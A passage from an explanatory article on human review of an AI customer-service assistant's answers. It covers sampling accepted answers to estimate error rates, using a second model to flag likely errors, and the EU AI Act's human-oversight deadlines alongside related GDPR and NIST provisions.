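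A program stood in for the reviewers and counted an error as fixed if the benchmark's data contained a clear correction. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, and in one run it never selected for review an answer that had overstated the scope of its evidence. A support team could use the formula to order routine cases, but a report of an overheating battery should go to the top however hard it is to resolve.

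### The errors that never reach a person

With the mix of questions above, the assistant would release about 580 wrong answers a day. A shop that judges its assistant by the escalation queue, which contains only rejected answers, would miss all of them.

The remedy is to have employees check a random sample of accepted answers. Checking 50 a day would take a little over three hours and turn up about eight errors. After a week, the shop would know its error rate to within about four percentage points. Finding rare errors requires larger samples. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including a wrong answer, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

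Sampling also provides labels for accepted answers, which Saketos and colleagues' system lacks. Without these labels, a developer can't tell whether a threshold still works months after it was set.

A second model can help find errors with fewer checks. In the cardiology study, 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the other accepted claims. The shop could therefore check more of the disputed answers, as long as it also samples undisputed ones and weights each group by its actual share of answers when estimating the overall error rate.

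The employees doing this work see fluent answers that are mostly right, as did the physicians who missed so much. They should find the answer in the sources before they read the assistant's. The shop can also plant a few known errors in the sample, without sending them to customers, and count how many the employees find. If they catch 60% of the planted errors and find eight real ones, the sample probably contains about 13 real errors.

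A sampled answer has already gone out, so each error needs a correction to the customer as well as an entry in a spreadsheet.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule on human oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to monitor them and to detect and address anomalies. That duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it from its original date of 2 August.

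| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the same dates. Legal 500 adds that they are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan on a further delay. In general, a high-risk system already on the market by the date that applies to it falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

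An assistant that answers refund questions is unlikely to count as high-risk, so disclosure is the duty that matters to the headphone shop today. A bank that used the same loop to assess creditworthiness would have to prepare for Article 14. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations that deploy high-risk systems must also make sure the people overseeing them are competent, and every organisation that deploys AI must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy.

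Other laws can give users a right to reach a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A refused loan could qualify, but a wrong statement about a refund deadline probably wouldn't. In the United States, the standards agency NIST recommends in its voluntary risk management framework that organisations define and document how people oversee their AI.

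*Flow-by-Flow* also cites scholars who doubt that such mandates protect anyone. One of them, Elish, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system without real control over it. An employee with four minutes per case, no access to the terms of sale and a target to meet would fit that description, even if the shop's paperwork showed a human had reviewed every escalated answer.
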